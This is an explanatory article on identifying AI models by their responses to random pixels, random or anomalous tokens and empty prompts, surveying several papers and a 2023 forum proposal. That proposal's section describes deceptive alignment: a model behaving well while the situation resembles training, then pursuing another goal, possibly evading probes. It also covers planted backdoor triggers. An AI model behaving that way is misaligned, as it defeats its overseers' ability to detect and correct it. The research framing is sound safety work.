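# Fingerprinting AI models by their responses to meaningless or random inputs

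## What model fingerprinting is, and the proposal to use meaningless inputs

Model fingerprinting means identifying a trained AI model from characteristic traces in its behaviour or internal workings. Its usual purpose is commercial. A developer who suspects that a rival's product is a copy of its own model sends the same inputs to both and compares the responses. These inputs can be meaningless, such as images of random pixels, strings of random words or even empty prompts. Models still respond to them, and two models that handle ordinary questions alike may respond quite differently. A more ambitious proposal, made in AI safety in 2023, was to use such responses to learn what rule a model had picked up in training, and to catch a dangerous rule early.

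A method like this is needed because models can pass the same tests and still behave differently on inputs the tests don't cover. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. Their final errors all fell within a band of 5%. Yang and Park then trained each model to find the angle between two lines drawn through four cities, using only examples in which all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. On new problems of that kind, the median model got 89% right. On problems that mixed the two regions, scores ranged from 7% to 50%. The earlier error was a poor guide to which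 models would do well on the mixed problems, as only two of the 27 models with the lowest error were among the 15 best. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found similar variation with real language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They tested 100 versions of the language model BERT, which scored within 1.2 points of one another on the standard test but anywhere from 0% to 66.2% on one unusual type of sentence.

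### Models, seeds and access

A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Before training starts, a random-number generator fills in the weights, and one number, the initialisation seed, determines what the generator produces. Researchers often use "seed" to cover the order of the training data as well. In Yang and Park's experiment, the effect of each depended on the other. When they paired the starting weights of one run with the data order of another, a run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights or its data order would do in the new combination.

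A model's training distribution is the range of inputs its training data come from, and an out-of-distribution input is one unlike those. The mixed-region problems were a mild case, whereas a picture of static is an extreme case for a network trained only on photographs.

Language models read and write text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

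$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software draws the next token from these probabilities, or simply takes the most likely one, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. An image classifier works similarly, but it uses a list of labels instead of a vocabulary and needs only one step. Neither process checks whether the input makes sense. The probabilities add up to 1 even for gibberish, so meaningless inputs still produce outputs that can be compared.

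Investigators have different levels of access to the models they study. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access is full access, including the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes for an input) and the ability to train it further. Partial access, such as seeing the output probabilities, falls into a grey-box category between the two. Work on fingerprinting often draws the line elsewhere. For example, *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts output probabilities as black-box. The difference matters in practice because an investigator who sees probabilities gets the whole distribution over the next token from one query, while an investigator who sees only text has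 to estimate it from repeated queries.

White-box fingerprints are generally more reliable than black-box ones. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes this to the stability of a model's weights, whereas outputs change from one sample to the next. In one small example, ranking Yang and Park's models by a simple measurement of their internal activations, taken before the second round of training, put 7 of the 15 best models in the top tenth. Ranking them by lowest error put only two there. But according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, white-box methods developed for text models did poorly at identifying models that also take images.

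### The parts of a fingerprint

A behavioural fingerprint is a summary of a model's responses to chosen inputs, used to distinguish that model and its descendants from others. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) divides every such scheme into three parts: the queries sent to the model, the summary of its answers, and the rule for deciding whether two summaries match. The paper calls the summary a "representation", a word that elsewhere in the field usually means a model's internal activations. The summary can simply be the list of answers. The rule is usually either a distance with a cut-off or a trained classifier, and in both cases the investigator needs fingerprints from unrelated models to know how much similarity to expect by chance.

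The choice of queries can do most of the work, as a deliberately simple method of theirs shows. The owner of a model picks an input that the model gets wrong and sends it to the suspect. If the suspect gives the same wrong answer, the owner flags it as a copy. An unaltered copy repeats every mistake, so the test always catches it. The risk is that an innocent model happens to make the same mistake, and Godinot and colleagues put a bound on that. Let the owner's model have accuracy $\alpha$ and the suspect accuracy $\alpha'$, and let the two disagree on a fraction $\delta$ of all inputs. Then the probability $\delta_C$ that they disagree on one of the owner's errors satisfies

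$$\delta_C \ge \frac{\delta - (1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose the owner's model is right on 90% of inputs, the suspect is right on 95%, and they disagree on 12%. A random input then has a 12% chance of revealing the difference. When the owner's model is right, the two disagree only if the suspect is wrong, which happens on at most 5% of inputs. The remaining disagreements, at least 7% of inputs, must fall within the 10% that the owner's model gets wrong. An input drawn from those errors therefore has at least a 70% chance of revealing the difference. On two existing sets of test cases, this method performed about as well as far more complicated ones.

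In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and convert the reply to zeros and ones. They compute 57 statistics for each sequence, 31 of them from a standard set of tests for the quality of random numbers, and a classifier uses these statistics to identify the model. With 32 queries, it picked the right model out of 237 candidates 77% of the time, compared with at most 33% for an existing method they adapted to the task. The method was much worse at recognising that a model was missing from the list of candidates. When a tenth of the models were new, it flagged 41% of them, and only 23% of its flags were correct.

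Those 237 candidates came from only 25 language models. They also differed in configuration: the operator's standing instructions to the model, the numerical precision of the weights, or the temperature, which controls how strongly the sampling favours likely tokens. Richardeau and colleagues had regulators in mind, who need to know whether the system in use is the one they audited. An owner looking for stolen copies instead needs a fingerprint that stays the same through such changes and through further training. A designer must therefore first decide what counts as the same model. When Richardeau and colleagues tried the existing method on models whose weights had been edited to remove their refusals of harmful requests, it generally identified them as the originals. An owner would want that result, but a safety regulator would need the method to detect the edit.

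All these fingerprints are intrinsic, meaning that an investigator can find them in a model nobody has modified for the purpose. Alternatively, an owner can plant a mark by writing a code into the weights or by training the model to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase. The second method creates a backdoor (a planted behaviour) with a trigger (the rare input that sets it off). Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, note that "fingerprint" used to refer only to the intrinsic kind and "watermark" to the planted kind, but that recent papers have blurred the two. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a large model online, and the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by a business partner's employee. A planted mark helps in such a case only if the developer added it before the leak, while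 an intrinsic fingerprint requires only a copy of the original for comparison. However, Godinot and colleagues note that intrinsic fingerprints, unlike watermarks, have no theoretical guarantee on false alarms, so confidence in them depends on testing.

### Kinds of meaningless input

Designers of intrinsic fingerprints have mostly used inputs close to real data. Among the methods for image classifiers that Godinot and colleagues surveyed, the most common queries were adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly by optimisation so that a model misclassifies them. Inputs without any content are less common. The obvious example for an image model is pixel noise, a picture in which every pixel takes a random value, and the counterpart for a language model is a string of random tokens.

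Anomalous tokens are entries in a model's vocabulary that almost never occurred in its training data. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that these tokens provoke odd behaviour in GPT-2 and GPT-3. An empty prompt gives the model no text to respond to, so the output reflects the model's defaults.

Requests for random answers, such as "pick a number from 1 to 100", are clear instructions, so they count as meaningless inputs only in a loose sense. Because they have no right answer, the model's habits determine which answer it gives. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) builds a fingerprint from ten requests of this kind, including a random letter, a random city and a coin flip, each in four languages. The fingerprint records how often the model gives each one-token answer.

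A program makes synthesised inputs by optimising them against a particular model, adjusting the pixels or tokens until the model gives a chosen response. The result can look like static to a person, but it is the opposite of random with respect to the model, and it may reveal quite different things than true noise does.

### The 2023 proposal

In February 2023 a writer on the forum LessWrong who goes by JDP proposed using responses to out-of-distribution inputs to detect dangerous models during training. He set the idea out in a section of a post by another author, who had run an accompanying experiment in which anomalous tokens linked several GPT-3 models to the earlier models they came from. (A user in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), an online thread, had reported that effect on 2 February.)

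JDP's target was a kind of mesa-optimiser. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined "mesa-optimization" for the situation in which a trained model is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. The worrying case is deceptive alignment, which *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes as a model performing well in training because it is trying to look aligned, for reasons of its own. JDP described this as a strategy for handling novelty, in which the model does the training task for as long as the situation resembles training and pursues a different goal once it clearly no longer does.

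He cited a toy demonstration by another forum user, MadHatter, in *trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer*, as evidence that such a thing could exist. A small network moved around a grid where staying on the diagonal counted as good behaviour and human control ended above a certain height. The network stayed on the diagonal up to that height and then left it. MadHatter later found a bug that had made this outcome more likely. With the bug fixed, 2 of 20 seeds produced a weaker form of the deceptive pattern, and 11 produced mostly or fully aligned behaviour. MadHatter had also built in the knowledge of when control would end, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether ordinary training produces deception. The variation across seeds is more relevant, because the proposal depends on identical training setups leading to different strategies.

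The main argument is that models trained on the same data agree on inputs where the data determine the output, so those inputs cannot tell them apart. The garbled output that follows a strange input comes from the same weights and computation as the model's good answers. Although people tend to dismiss it as noise, it should therefore carry information about which of the many possible rules that fit the data this model has learned. An input provides zero bits of information if every candidate rule gives the same output, and one bit if it splits the candidates into equal halves. Twenty independent splits of that kind would in principle separate about a million candidates.

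To get from there to a safety method, JDP relied on several further premises. He listed most of them briefly, with links to suggestive papers, and did not argue for them at length. In order, the claims are:

1. Training depends on its path. Runs on the same data can settle in different basins, regions of weight space within which one can average models without a large rise in error.
2. Researchers can detect a boundary between basins by averaging the weights of two models and measuring the error of the result. A sharp rise means there is a barrier between them.
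3. Most apparent barriers are spurious. Reordering the units inside a network changes the list of weights and leaves the function as it was. A matching algorithm can undo the reordering, and the barriers that remain should be real.
4. Some real barriers separate different generalisation strategies, meaning different rules for inputs that the training data did not settle.
5. A training run enters its final basin fairly early.
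6. Responses to out-of-distribution inputs reveal the strategy.
7. As models grow, fundamentally new strategies become rarer, so fingerprints from small models remain valid for large ones.

If all this holds, developers could find deceptive strategies in models too small to be dangerous and record their fingerprints. They could then check a large training run early on, stop it if the fingerprint matched, and start again with a new seed. Checking early was also JDP's main answer to the worry that a capable model might evade the probe. No one knows how many restarts this would take. In Yang and Park's experiment, which did not involve deception, about one seed in 19 gave a good model, and a developer with similar odds would want to check very early.

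Some of these premises are better supported than others. The first and fourth have some direct support. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the BERT models that handled McCoy and colleagues' unusual sentences were in a different basin from those that failed. JDP introduced the seventh as an added assumption, arguing that there are only so many ways to solve a problem. One reader replied that the number of basins might just as well grow with the size of the network.

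The most damaging objection in the comments concerns the sixth. A fingerprint may separate models by trivial differences and miss the one that matters. The commenter, who otherwise liked the idea, used the accompanying experiment as an example. Anomalous tokens rarely appear in training, so the numbers that represent them inside the network probably stay close to their random starting values. Two models that respond alike to such a token may have nothing of interest in common beyond those starting values. JDP's argument establishes that a response to noise depends on the weights, but not that it depends on the part of the weights that encodes the model's strategy.

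Later results have strengthened the objection. Richardeau and colleagues could often tell apart two copies of one model that ran at different temperatures. The copies have the same weights, and so encode the same rule, but their fingerprints differ. For JDP's purpose, a fingerprint would have to vary little among models that share a strategy and a good deal between models that do not. The commenter concluded that it would need to be much less sensitive than the one in the experiment. Finding the right sensitivity takes examples of both kinds, including at least one model that researchers are confident is deceptive and that is still too weak to do harm. The commenter doubted that this would be easy.

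## How trained networks respond to inputs unlike their training data

JDP's proposal works only if a network's responses to strange inputs carry information about the rule it has learned. How much they can carry depends on what the network computes when nothing in the input resembles its training data. Two lines of research seem to conflict on this. In one, the network gives some answer with very high confidence, and in the other it defaults to the same answer for every such input.

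### Confidence far from the data

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks. Their layers multiply incoming activations by weights and add fixed offsets called biases, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces each negative result with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such a network assigns nearly 100% confidence to one class when an input is far enough away in nearly any direction.

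A unit is on for an input $x$ when its value is positive. As long as the input changes without switching any unit on or off, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is $Vx + a$ for some fixed matrix $V$ and constant vector $a$. The number of on-off patterns is finite, so they divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

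Now multiply $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves the input outwards along a straight ray. The ray can't come back to a region it has left, because convexity would put the whole stretch in between inside that region. With only finitely many regions to cross, the ray must end up in one that it never leaves. There, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

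where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The second term is fixed and the first grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so softmax pushes the probability of the leading class towards 1. The proof needs the rows for different classes to differ, which Hein and colleagues think almost any normally trained network will satisfy.

With two classes, the leading class has probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the logit gap. Suppose the offsets cancel and the gap at $x$ is 0.2, so the confidence is 55%. Multiplying $x$ by 10 raises the gap to 2 and the confidence to 88%. Multiplying $x$ by 100 raises the gap to 20 and brings the confidence within about two parts in a billion of 100%, although scaling adds no information about the input.

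This argument doesn't depend on training, so it also holds for random weights. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) gives a related result for trained networks. When fully connected ReLU networks with far more weights than the data require are trained by gradient descent, their outputs approach linear functions as inputs move away from the origin in any direction. Very far from the origin, the only informative part of a response is therefore which label scores highest.

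Real images can't be very far from the training data, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to such images, so they tested networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They used two kinds of noise images, uniform random pixels and training images with the pixels shuffled, and blurred both. In a separate test, they multiplied unblurred noise by a constant until the network was 99.9% confident.

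| Training data | Mean confidence on test images | On blurred noise | On blurred noise, after extra training on noise | Median scaling for 99.9% confidence, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 10.0% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 10.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 10.0% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 1.0% | 9.9 |

The extra training taught the networks to spread their probability evenly over the labels whenever the input was noise. It worked almost perfectly and changed the error on real images by less than one percentage point. This is a problem for fingerprinting because anyone who holds a stolen model could probably overwrite its noise responses with little loss of accuracy. The training was less effective on inputs close to the noise, however, and when Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the input that drew the most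 confident answer, three of the four retrained networks were again about 95% confident or more.

### Drift towards a constant answer

The networks in the table were still less confident on noise than on real images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a more general pattern behind such drops in confidence. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to move towards one constant. That constant is often close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution. For an ordinary classifier, it is the share of each class in the training labels. If 70% of the training photographs show dogs, the network's output for static should drift towards 70% "dog".

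Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. They measured how unfamiliar a new set of inputs was by training a small separate classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant. The trend held for three training objectives and for both convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image) and transformers, the design behind most language models.

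Kang and colleagues propose that training leaves each layer sensitive mainly to the fairly small set of directions that matter for the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produce activations that largely miss those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, and by the last layers the biases determine most of the output. When the researchers computed their networks' output with the input signal set to zero at a late layer, the result closely matched the optimal constant. In networks trained to predict a value together with its uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs, so such inputs do not simply make all outputs smaller.

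If the drift were complete, two models trained on the same labels would respond identically to noise, even if they had learned different rules. Their responses would reveal facts about the training set-up. For example, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer to a ten-class problem, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming any one class gives an average reward of −3.5 across all images, so the network's default was to abstain, and it abstained more as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images does not default to abstaining.

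Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial versions of handwritten digits moved the outputs away from the constant, perhaps because the optimisation aligns the input with the directions the weights respond to. A network trained to guess ages from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but predicted higher ages when impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels) was added. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, this is a small example of what JDP hoped for, a response to noise that exposes a feature the model relies on.

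The two accounts are compatible. Near any input, a ReLU network computes $Vx + a$. If the input has normal brightness but no familiar structure, $Vx$ can be small and the constant $a$ dominates, roughly as Kang and colleagues describe. If the same input is made much larger, $Vx$ overtakes $a$, as in the theorem. The measurements on CIFAR-10 fall between these cases. The dataset has ten equally sized classes, so a complete drift to the constant would leave 10% confidence, but Hein and colleagues measured 82.5%.

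Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a network's activations to a standard mean and spread, so making the input ten times larger has little effect beyond that step. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that a single such step is enough to keep a network's behaviour stable outside its training range. Nearly all modern language models contain some kind of normalisation, and their inputs are tokens from a fixed list, which can't be scaled up. Drift towards a default is the more relevant account for these models, but there is less evidence that it applies to them. Only one of the datasets Kang and colleagues used was text, and it consisted of Amazon reviews, with no gibberish. Of the unfamiliar reviews, they kept only those the model had misclassified, and models tend to be less sure of those anyway.

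### What noise reveals about image classifiers

Networks that give the same label to every noise image can still differ in which label they give. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, fed uniform random pixels to several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. DenseNet, a convolutional network, labelled all the noise "bird", while a vision transformer (ViT) labelled it "frog" or "automobile". The training labels give no reason to prefer any of these, so the choice must come from the architecture or the training run. The published pictures compare architectures on noise but don't compare several seeds of each, so they can't show which of the two is responsible.

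The paper also offers a proof that nearly constant output is inevitable for any network that varies smoothly. Let $n$ be the number of pixel values and let the output $f$ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose $f$ changes by at most $L/\sqrt{n}$ per unit of distance, so that $L$ limits the change between opposite corners of the input space. For an image of uniform random pixels, $f$ then lies within $t$ of its median with probability at least

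$$1 - \frac{L}{\pi t\sqrt{n}}\,e^{-\pi n t^2/L^2}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the output is almost always within 0.05 of the median if $L = 1$. But real classifiers are much less smooth. If shifting every pixel value by a tenth of its range can turn a confident answer into a confident rejection, $L$ is about 10 or more, and at $L = 10$ the guaranteed probability of being within 0.05 of the median is only 10%. The pictures are therefore better evidence than the proof that the output is nearly constant.

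Closer to the training data, the random seed does affect a network's responses. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli and colleagues took three training images at a time, drew the plane through them, and recorded the label each network gave at 2,500 points on it. They used 500 triplets and five training runs per architecture. Two runs agreed on 83.7% of the points for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, 75.1% for the vision transformer, and 66.5% for MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. The paper's supplement reports agreement on ordinary test images of 96.0%, 86.9% and 82.6%, respectively. Disagreement between runs was therefore about four times as high on the planes as on test images for ResNet-18, and about twice as high for the other two.

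The convolutional networks had similar boundaries between classes, while the transformer and MLP-Mixer differed from them and from each other. Blends of real images look more promising than random noise for telling apart models trained on the same data, at least when only the predicted labels are visible.

The labels a network gives to random noise contain information about the network, given enough of them. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, borrowed a technique from the study of human and animal vision. They fed a million noise images to a small convolutional network that was 99.2% accurate on handwritten digits, then averaged the images that received each label. An image labelled "3" will tend, by chance, to be slightly brighter where the network detects the strokes of a 3, and averaging cancels the rest of the noise. The averages for the digits 0 to 7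 were easy to recognise by eye. The network labelled most of the noise images "8".

Borji and Lin then used the averages as a classifier, assigning each test digit to the average it matched best. This classified 25.8% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The averages from logistic regression, a much simpler method with no hidden layers, did not look like digits but classified 47.6% correctly. The technique recovers a first-order approximation of a classifier, so it suits models that are close to linear. It missed most of what made the convolutional network accurate.

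The method also did poorly on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Borji and Lin ran a million noise images with some added structure through seven pretrained networks. Two networks put every image in the same category, so their labels carried no information. The best of the seven sets of averages classified 0.18% of photographs correctly, against 0.1% for guessing. The test was harsher than necessary because the noise images were 32 pixels wide, while the networks were designed for images 224 pixels wide.

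Output probabilities give an investigator more information than labels alone. In *Black Boxes, White Noise*, Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023) tested whether noise can show that two classifiers do the same job. They collected 56,355 classifiers from GitHub and compared some of them with their own reference networks. Each pair received 20,000 inputs made of random values between −1 and 1. For each label, they ranked the inputs by the probability each network gave that label, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation. They counted an average correlation of 0.2 or more across the labels as a match. Because rankings ignore the overall level of the probabilities, the comparison can work even when each network's outputs barely vary, provided that the small variations rank the inputs similarly in both networks.

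To check the verdicts, the researchers ran each candidate on the reference network's real test data and counted it as truly similar if it scored above 65%. The noise comparison was right for 94% of roughly a thousand pairs. This is impressive, but over a third of the pairs came from Iris, a dataset whose inputs are just four measurements of a flower. Twenty thousand random points cover a four-dimensional space quite densely, but come nowhere near covering the 784 dimensions of a digit image.

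Of the 43 true matches that the method rejected, 38 came from comparisons with a convolutional reference network. Nearly all the candidates in those comparisons had other architectures, and the method found no matches among them. Comparing the networks' labels on noise chosen so that the reference gave each label equally often recovered 12 of the rejected matches. So two networks can both classify digits almost perfectly and still respond to noise in unrelated ways.

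In a smaller controlled test, the two most similar networks had the same design and training data but were trained separately. Networks trained on different halves of the digit data also matched the reference. The method therefore detects a shared task within a family of architectures. It could not prove theft, because a network trained independently in the same way would also match.

### Language models given meaningless prompts

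A language model with nothing to go on could in principle give every token the same probability. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, measured how far models stay from that. His measure, entropic deviation, is

$$ED(p) = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log V}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $V$ is now the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. It is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and 1 when a single token has all the probability. Hryszko used empty prompts, random characters, nonsense syllables, bare openings such as "The" and requests for random output. He let the models write about 500 tokens after each and averaged over every position.

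Three large transformers, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, averaged about 0.30 on meaningless prompts and 0.34 on meaningful ones such as news and fiction. Among the meaningless prompts, random characters gave the lowest value, 0.27, and empty prompts the highest, 0.31. Mamba2, a smaller model that uses a state space architecture, averaged 0.62. Hryszko concludes that the weights, more than the prompt, keep the output away from uniform. The three transformers were within 0.005 of one another, so this measure alone could not distinguish them. A usable fingerprint would have to record which tokens receive the probability.

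A model falling back on plain token frequencies might explain the 0.30. Word frequencies in natural language are roughly inversely proportional to their rank, and for 150,000 tokens with such frequencies the formula gives 0.31. Hryszko mentions this baseline but doesn't calculate it. Such a fallback would be the textual equivalent of the drift that Kang and colleagues describe.

However, the measurements vary too much for the models to have been falling back on frequencies, which would give about 0.31 at every position. Hryszko reports an average standard deviation of 0.44 within each transformer's output, close to the maximum of 0.46 for a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.30. Almost every position must therefore have been close to 0 or 1, with the model either nearly indifferent between all its tokens or nearly certain of one. A model that was indifferent at about two-thirds of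 positions would write gibberish, even after a news article. It seems more likely that the software failed to record the logits at many positions and stored equal values instead. That would also explain why changing the temperature made almost no difference to the transformers, since equal logits stay equal at any temperature.

Mamba2's figures show neither oddity, so the contrast between the two designs may be an artefact. Even if the recordings are sound, most of the 500 positions follow text the model already wrote, and only the first few measure its response to a meaningless prompt. Hryszko lists a position-by-position analysis as future work, which would settle both questions.

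## Random and anomalous tokens given to language models

Hryszko's measure could not separate the three transformers because it ignores which tokens receive the probability. The experiment published alongside JDP's proposal in February 2023 relied on that information. It used " SolidGoldMagikarp", one of the anomalous tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had found, to trace several of OpenAI's models back to the models they came from.

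### Tracing GPT-3 models with one odd token

Developers fix a language model's vocabulary before training it, sometimes using different text from the training data. GPT-3 had the same vocabulary as GPT-2. Its anomalous tokens probably arose because some strings were common enough in GPT-2's data to get their own tokens but hardly occurred in GPT-3's more carefully filtered data.

The embedding of such a token, the list of numbers that represents it at the network's input, therefore probably stays close to its random starting values. The experimenter reasoned that this embedding might happen to lie near those of real words, in which case the model would treat the token as if it had a similar meaning. Only models with the same random starting values would share this coincidence.

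A base model has learned only to continue text. OpenAI had trained several base models further to follow instructions. The experimenter asked each of these instruction-tuned models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", noted a token it strongly favoured as the start of its answer, and looked up the probability that five base models gave that token.

| Instruction-tuned model | Favoured token and its probability | Highest probability in a base model | Next highest |
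|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re", 24% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An", 65% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go", 12% | curie, 2.8% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis", 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32% | davinci, 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist", 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 33% | ada, 0.06% |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc", 67% | babbage, 0.02% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
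| davinci-instruct-beta | "e", 23% | babbage, 0.07% | davinci, 0.06% |

The clearest result was for text-davinci-002, which was almost certain to begin its answer with "dis", as in "disperse". Its known base model, code-davinci-002, gave that token a probability of 32%, while every other base model gave it less than 0.04%. code-davinci-002 also gave 33% to "dist", as in "distribute", which was the answer of its other descendant, text-davinci-003. Each descendant favored a different one of the base model's two odd answers, so the two hardly resembled each other. text-davinci-002 gave "dist" a probability of about four in a billion, and an investigator who compared only the two descendants would have missed the relationship.

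The match for text-ada-001 is much weaker. Its presumed base model was only about one and a half times as likely as the runner-up to produce the token, and a random guess among the five candidates would be right a fifth of the time. The experimenter could not match text-davinci-001 or davinci-instruct-beta to a base model. Their base models may not have been among the five, or the instruction training may have created the odd answers.

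The experiment also can't show that the random starting values were responsible. The four older base models differ in size, so they could not have shared starting weights, and their descendants also inherited everything the base models had learned. Ordinary prompts might have linked the same pairs, but the experimenter did not report testing them as a control. One commenter on the post called for a thorough analysis of false positives and false negatives on models of known parentage.

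### A planted mark made of under-trained tokens

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UTF*, use tokens of this kind to plant an ownership mark in a model. Besides its input embedding, each token has a second list of numbers, which the network uses at its output end to compute the token's logit. A token that never occurs in the training text is never the right next token, so training keeps pushing its logit down. This makes the output lists of such tokens similar to one another, even if their input embeddings have barely moved. To find these tokens, Cai and colleagues remove a component common to the whole vocabulary from the output lists, then average the lists of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders. They select the 2% of tokens whose lists point most nearly in the same direction as that average.

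They draw 11 to 15 of these tokens at random to form a secret trigger, and five to form the reply. They train the model for 30 rounds on copies of this single pair. To check a suspect model later, the owner sends it the trigger and looks for the reply, which requires seeing only the model's text output.

Cai and colleagues tried four models, each with about 7 billion weights, and all four learned the pair made from under-trained tokens. The researchers then sent each marked model 500 strings of random tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the secret reply to 5.6% of them and Vicuna to 2.8%, while AmberChat and Gemma never gave it. The mark was much less specific when the pair was made from ordinary tokens. Vicuna and Gemma failed to learn that pair, and Llama gave the secret reply to 92.6% of the random strings.

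These false triggers occur in models that do carry the mark, so they don't lead to false accusations. An unmarked model is very unlikely to produce five particular rare tokens by accident. But a thief could stumble on the mark and train it away. The random strings came from the whole vocabulary, so most of them probably contained no under-trained token. A thief who knew the method would search among the under-trained tokens, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge would make the trigger easier to find.

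The mark survived further training of Llama on each of four datasets, including mathematics problems and multilingual dialogue. It also had little effect on scores on two standard benchmarks. Both results probably occurred because ordinary text rarely contains these tokens, so little else in the model depends on them. This counts against JDP's proposal, because if an owner can rewrite a model's response to an under-trained token without noticeably changing its other behaviour, the response may reveal little about that behaviour.

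### Token preferences before any training

Random sequences test more of the network than a single anomalous token does. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transformer is biased towards certain tokens before training, and that a trace of this bias survives training. A companion paper, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026), explains where the bias comes from.

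Li and colleagues fed untrained models 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which token each model ranked as most likely to come next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an unbiased model would rank any given token first about once in 50,000 sequences. An untrained GPT-2-type model with 1.2 billion weights ranked one token first for 6.35% of 1,024-token sequences. With another seed, it favoured a different token, which came first 10.2% of the time. The effect was far weaker in small Llama 2-type models, whose favourite token came first in only 6 to 9 of the 10,000 sequences and changed with sequence length. SeedPrints was tested largely on Llama-type models, for which a simple count of favourite tokens would not be a reliable fingerprint.

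The preference arises because common activation functions treat positive and negative values differently. ReLU, for example, never produces a negative number. If its inputs are random with mean 0 and variance 1, its outputs have an average of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and a mean square of $1/2$. Because the average is above zero, two unrelated inputs produce patterns that partly overlap. Their expected cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, is

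$$\frac{(1/\sqrt{2\pi})^2}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32$$

The random weights that follow turn this shared part into a direction that depends on the seed. Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, then strengthens the effect. In an untrained model, attention roughly averages all the tokens so far, which cancels the parts that differ. In a simplified model with sequences of $T$ tokens, the similarity rises to $T/(T+\pi-1)$, or 0.98 for 128 tokens.

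In a full 12-layer model, Li and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.46 between the final activations for different random sequences. The similarity was 0.25 with attention removed and practically zero with only attention left. Because the final activations all lean in one direction, the model keeps predicting the tokens whose output vectors lie closest to that direction. This resembles the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues found in trained networks, except that here the answer is determined by the seed rather than the training labels.

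### How SeedPrints tests for a common origin

Training overwrites most of these preferences. Tong and colleagues took the tokens that an untrained model most and least favoured and compared each token's probabilities across 10,000 random sequences with those in later checkpoints of the same model. The average rank correlation was only about 0.006, but it stayed above a random baseline and levelled off as training continued. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *SeedPrints* describes the biases as weak but detectable throughout training.

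The test itself compares two models as follows.

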